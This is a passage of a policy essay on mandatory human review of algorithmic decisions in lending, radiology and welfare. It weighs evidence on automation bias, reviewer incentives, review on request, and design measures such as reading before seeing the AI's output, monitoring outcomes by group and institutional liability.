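Ben Green is the best-known critic of such requirements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for them. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of human oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

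Evidence from medicine partly supports Green's doubts about whether reviewers can spot errors. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that companies set "an impossible task" when they automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well.

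That goes too far as a general rule. A machine can be better on average and still be wrong in cases that a person can recognise. Loan officers at the Chinese lender got information from interviews that the model did not have, and Lu's evaluators made better decisions when they could see that the algorithm's reasons conflicted. The first premise is true where the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, or a specific sign that its output is unreliable, but doubtful where she looks at the same image or file as the machine and has less time.

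Reviewers who spot an error may still have little reason to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients notices of supposed debts, staff had targets for the number of notices, and many sent them without a proper check. Doctors who fear lawsuits and bankers loyal to their employers' guidelines also have reasons to accept a machine's recommendation.

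The AI Act and Colorado's law both require reviewers to have authority, which would rule out the Polish managers' ban, but neither law would clearly rule out a target for the number of files reviewed per hour. Sterz and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, argue that a reviewer needs information, a way to intervene, the power to do so and the right intentions. Employers shape those intentions through pay, targets and promotion.

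The third premise is that the reviewer should answer for the result. She should answer for what she controlled, such as whether she opened a letter on her desk, but not for how the developer trained the model or how many files the bank gave her. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, it would have investigators ask why the system produced so many alerts. A law can require human review without accepting this premise. Colorado's law, for example, assigns fault to companies and does not mention their employees.

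### What the person affected can add

The best defence of human review is that the person affected often knows what went wrong, so the reviewer does not have to find errors unaided. A borrower may know that she repaid a debt, and a patient may know that a scar on her scan comes from an operation. Each needs somebody who will listen and can change the decision.

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them by mistake, and the bank has 1,000 minutes of an officer's time for reviews.

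| | Review every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Minutes per case | 1 | 10 |
| Mistakes among them | 50 (5%) | 30 (30%) |
| Share of those mistakes the officer catches | 20% | 67% |
| Mistakes corrected | 10 | 20 |

The catch rates are assumptions, but an officer plausibly finds more mistakes when she has ten times as long and the applicant tells her where to look. But when files are reviewed only on request, nobody looks at those of the twenty wrongly refused applicants who never ask, perhaps because they don't know they can or don't expect anyone to listen. Applicants also can't point out an error they cannot see, such as a slight overestimate of all women's risk.

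Human review may also be worth having even when it doesn't change the decision. Someone who has lost the chance of a home can reasonably want to put her side to a person, hear that person's reasons and know that her account could have made a difference. More accurate software doesn't meet that wish. A human reviewer can meet it only with the authority to approve an application that the model rejected.

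This defence is a stronger argument for a right to review on request than for a rule that a person must check every case. It also doesn't resolve Green's main worry, because a lender can still point to its appeals process instead of fixing its model. Colorado has moved in the direction he warned about. Its new law gives people a right to review but, according to Goodwin, drops the impact assessments that would have made companies examine the system itself.

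### Comparing design measures

Hospitals and lenders can change how reviewers work without waiting for the law. The main proposals deal with different errors, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the AI's output | Automation bias | More lenient mock jurors and more trusting patients; effect on accuracy unclear |
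| Stated error rates | Too much or too little trust in the AI | Clear effect on mock jurors, but little evidence about reviewers |
| Written reasons for overrides | Favouritism, and counting the same fact twice | Correlations at one lender |
| Monitoring of outcomes by group | Discrimination by the model or the reviewer | Audits have found errors that overall accuracy hid |
| Liability for the institution | Reviewers who take the blame for faults they can't control | Mostly argument |

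A radiologist who must give her own reading before seeing the AI's cannot simply copy it. Mock jurors were more lenient toward radiologists who worked this way, but this doesn't show whether radiologists find more disease that way. Comparing the first and final readings also helps measure automation bias, because it shows when the AI changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

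If every radiologist had to read every image unaided first, hospitals would lose much of the reading time that software saved in the MASAI trial. A trial that gave radiologists the same software and varied only when they saw its output would show whether reading unaided first improves accuracy. Until then, the argument for reading first is strongest where errors do the most harm and there are few cases, as with suspected strokes.

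Error rates helped mock jurors see that a radiologist could reasonably disagree with an AI. They should help the radiologist too, but she can't tell from an overall rate which results to doubt. EDPS therefore recommends that systems also give a confidence score for each output. It also notes that systems often can't assess their own limits, so the score may be high in the unusual cases where the reviewer most needs a warning. Hospitals would have to check whether results with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, including for small groups of patients.

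Explanations of the AI's reasoning do not reliably improve human review. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. They chose significantly less accurately when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A coherent explanation of a wrong answer contains none of the conflicts that alerted Lu's loan evaluators.

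Written reasons let a bank tell a good override from one made as a favour. The evidence from the Chinese lender's notes is only correlational, because the company had no comparison group of officers who wrote nothing. Requiring reasons can also backfire, because an officer who has to write a paragraph to disagree with the AI, but only click to agree, may agree to avoid the writing. A bank could prevent this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements, or by asking officers for their reasons before they see the AI's recommendation.

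Monitoring results by group catches errors that reviewers cannot see in a single file, such as those that Coots and colleagues found. It can also cover reviewers' overrides, which might favour one group even if the model does not. However, it needs enough cases. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a company invites four of ten men and three of ten women to a job interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the developer's fairness limit of 80%, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. A bank with 50 applicants from each of two groups could easily see approval rates of 60% and 45% by chance, though chance would almost never produce that gap with 1,000 applicants from each.

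Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fair result, and the limit a developer sets may not match what discrimination law requires. Monitoring usually detects unfair results too late to protect the people in the data. A lender that discovers in December that it overcharged women all year can repay them only if it kept the records and is willing to.

Making the institution liable puts the cost on whoever sets the workload and buys the software. It should weaken a doctor's incentive to agree with an AI for fear of being sued, and it makes a moral crumple zone less likely. The evidence is thin, because no experiment described here changed who was liable and measured how reviewers responded. A hospital that pays for every missed flag may also pass the pressure on by disciplining radiologists who disagree with the AI. Colorado's ban on shifting liability by contract covers only developers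 and the companies that use their systems, so a bank could still dismiss the loan officer who signed the decision.

Institutions can also test reviewers directly. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which EDPS describes, to insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. A hospital could do the same with old scans on which it knows the AI was wrong, and measure how often its radiologists catch the errors. This would test the first premise of mandatory review, that reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. The hospital would have to keep these scans separate from real patients' records and use them sparingly enough not to slow down care.

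### A reviewer who reassures people

A human reviewer can be useful to an institution even without improving its decisions. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues and by Bigman and Gray, participants were more willing to accept a computer that only advised a doctor, although they had no figures on how often the doctor would catch its mistakes. If something goes wrong, the person who signed off is also likely to get a larger share of the blame than if she had worked with a human colleague instead of a computer.

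A hospital or bank that cares mainly about acceptance and blame therefore has little reason to pay for a careful reviewer, since a hurried one may do almost as well. But German participants trusted an eye doctor less if he saw the software's diagnosis before forming his own view. People seem to notice some signs that a review adds little, but they can't see how long the reviewer spent.

How often reviewers agree with the machine doesn't show whether their review works. EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the other 5% were the cases the system got wrong or a random selection. EDPS also cites Laux's proposal to require institutions to disclose whether their human oversight is genuine or symbolic, and to publish test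 results on how well it works. A hospital would then report how often its doctors changed the AI's result and how often later tests supported the change.

Reassurance still has some value. If patients refuse accurate software unless a doctor is involved, involving one gets them a better diagnosis even if the doctor never corrects the software. The hospital can offer this reassurance honestly by telling patients what the doctor does. The doctor may discuss the result, answer questions and reopen the case if patients have information the software did not have. The hospital should not let patients believe the doctor reads the scan if that isn't true.
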